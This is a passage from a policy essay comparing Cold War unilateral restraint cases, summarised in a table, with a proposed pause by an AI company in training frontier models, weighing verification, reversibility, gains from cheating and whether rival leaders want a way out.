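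Neither side risked much, because each would still have had enough long-range missiles to deter an attack if the other had cheated. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its withdrawals, and without inspections nobody could settle the question. Bidgood treats Bush's initiative as another use of GRIT, though Bush started with a very large step and Gorbachev already wanted to make similar cuts. The main advantage over a treaty was speed, since a treaty could have taken years to negotiate while the nuclear-armed Soviet Union fell apart.

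### Four conditions for matching

| Case | Response | Could others see compliance? | Could the first side reverse the step? | Gain from cheating | Did the other side's leaders want a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Matched, then broken | Large explosions yes, preparations no | Yes, after months of preparation | Moderate, a head start in new weapons | Partly, but less by 1961 |
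| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet programme expanded | American halt partly, Soviet work no | Slowly, after destroying stockpiles | Potentially large if secret | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Matched by scientists | Mostly, within a small field | Yes, at once | Small and hard to publish | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Ignored | Mostly | Yes, within weeks | Small, since hidden tests had to be small | No |
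| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Matched | Poorly | Withdrawals yes, destruction slowly | Small | Yes |

The last column fits the responses best. The United States ignored a test halt it could largely check, while the Soviet Union matched withdrawals that neither side could check properly. Being able to check therefore seems to matter less for starting mutual restraint than whether the rival's leaders already want it. Checking matters more for making restraint last, especially when a side could gain a lot by cheating.

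Several explanations could fit five cases equally well. Whether leaders wanted a way out is also better judged from evidence that predates their decisions than from the decisions themselves. Reagan wanted new weapons when Gorbachev made his offer, and the Soviet leadership was already afraid of losing warheads in 1991. The 1969 case is harder to judge because some Soviet commanders wanted to close their programme but lost the argument.

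### How an AI training delay compares

An AI training delay meets the first condition poorly. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a large nuclear explosion, but nothing comparable reveals a training run. Satellites can show that a data centre is running, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference. They should also look for preparations for a training run, such as finished training data and a reserved block of chips, because everyone missed the preparations for nuclear tests in 1961. Without these checks, a company could keep its promise until the last day and then start months ahead of its rivals.

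The second condition is easier to meet. Anthropic can start pretraining as soon as it decides to, because it has kept its chips and staff, but it can't recover the lost time. After the Soviet tests of 1961, the United States could take seven months to prepare its own large test series because it already had enough warheads to deter an attack. An AI developer with a three-month lead has no comparable reserve to rely on while it restarts.

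Cheating would also be much more profitable than in most of the older cases, because an AI company could sell a model it had trained during a supposed pause, whereas a government didn't win customers by secretly testing a bomb. The closest parallel is the insulin race, in which scientists broke a rule to get ahead by months, with far less money at stake. This makes a long pause in training harder to sustain than the pause of 1974, even if every leading researcher supports it.

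Several American chief executives have said they want a way out of the AI race, but they also answer to investors. Bush and Gorbachev could order their own forces to withdraw weapons within days, whereas Amodei and Altman can each stop only one company. China's leaders could probably order all of the country's companies to stop, but they are undecided.

Anthropic's delay follows part of Osgood's method because it is limited, announced and reversible. But the company will decide whether to extend it based on its own progress on safety, not on whether anyone responds. Amodei also combined his call for a slower pace with a demand for tighter chip controls on China, whereas Osgood wanted the first steps to make a rival less afraid.

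The 14-day wait before using new models for AI research would make a better first step. Anthropic could let evaluators confirm the wait and then, antitrust law permitting, double it if OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted one too. If neither responded, Anthropic would have lost little and could try something else, such as sharing the results of a dangerous test.

A rival also has to believe that the first step is real. Ovchinnikov won funding partly because Soviet leaders found it easy to believe that the Americans were still working in secret. Chinese laboratories that want more chips, and American ones that want fewer rules, have a similar reason to say that a competitor's pause is fake. The Soviet health minister's tour in 1972 did little to end such suspicions. Evaluators whom the rival had helped choose, with access to the pausing company's training schedule and chips, would have a better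 chance of easing them.
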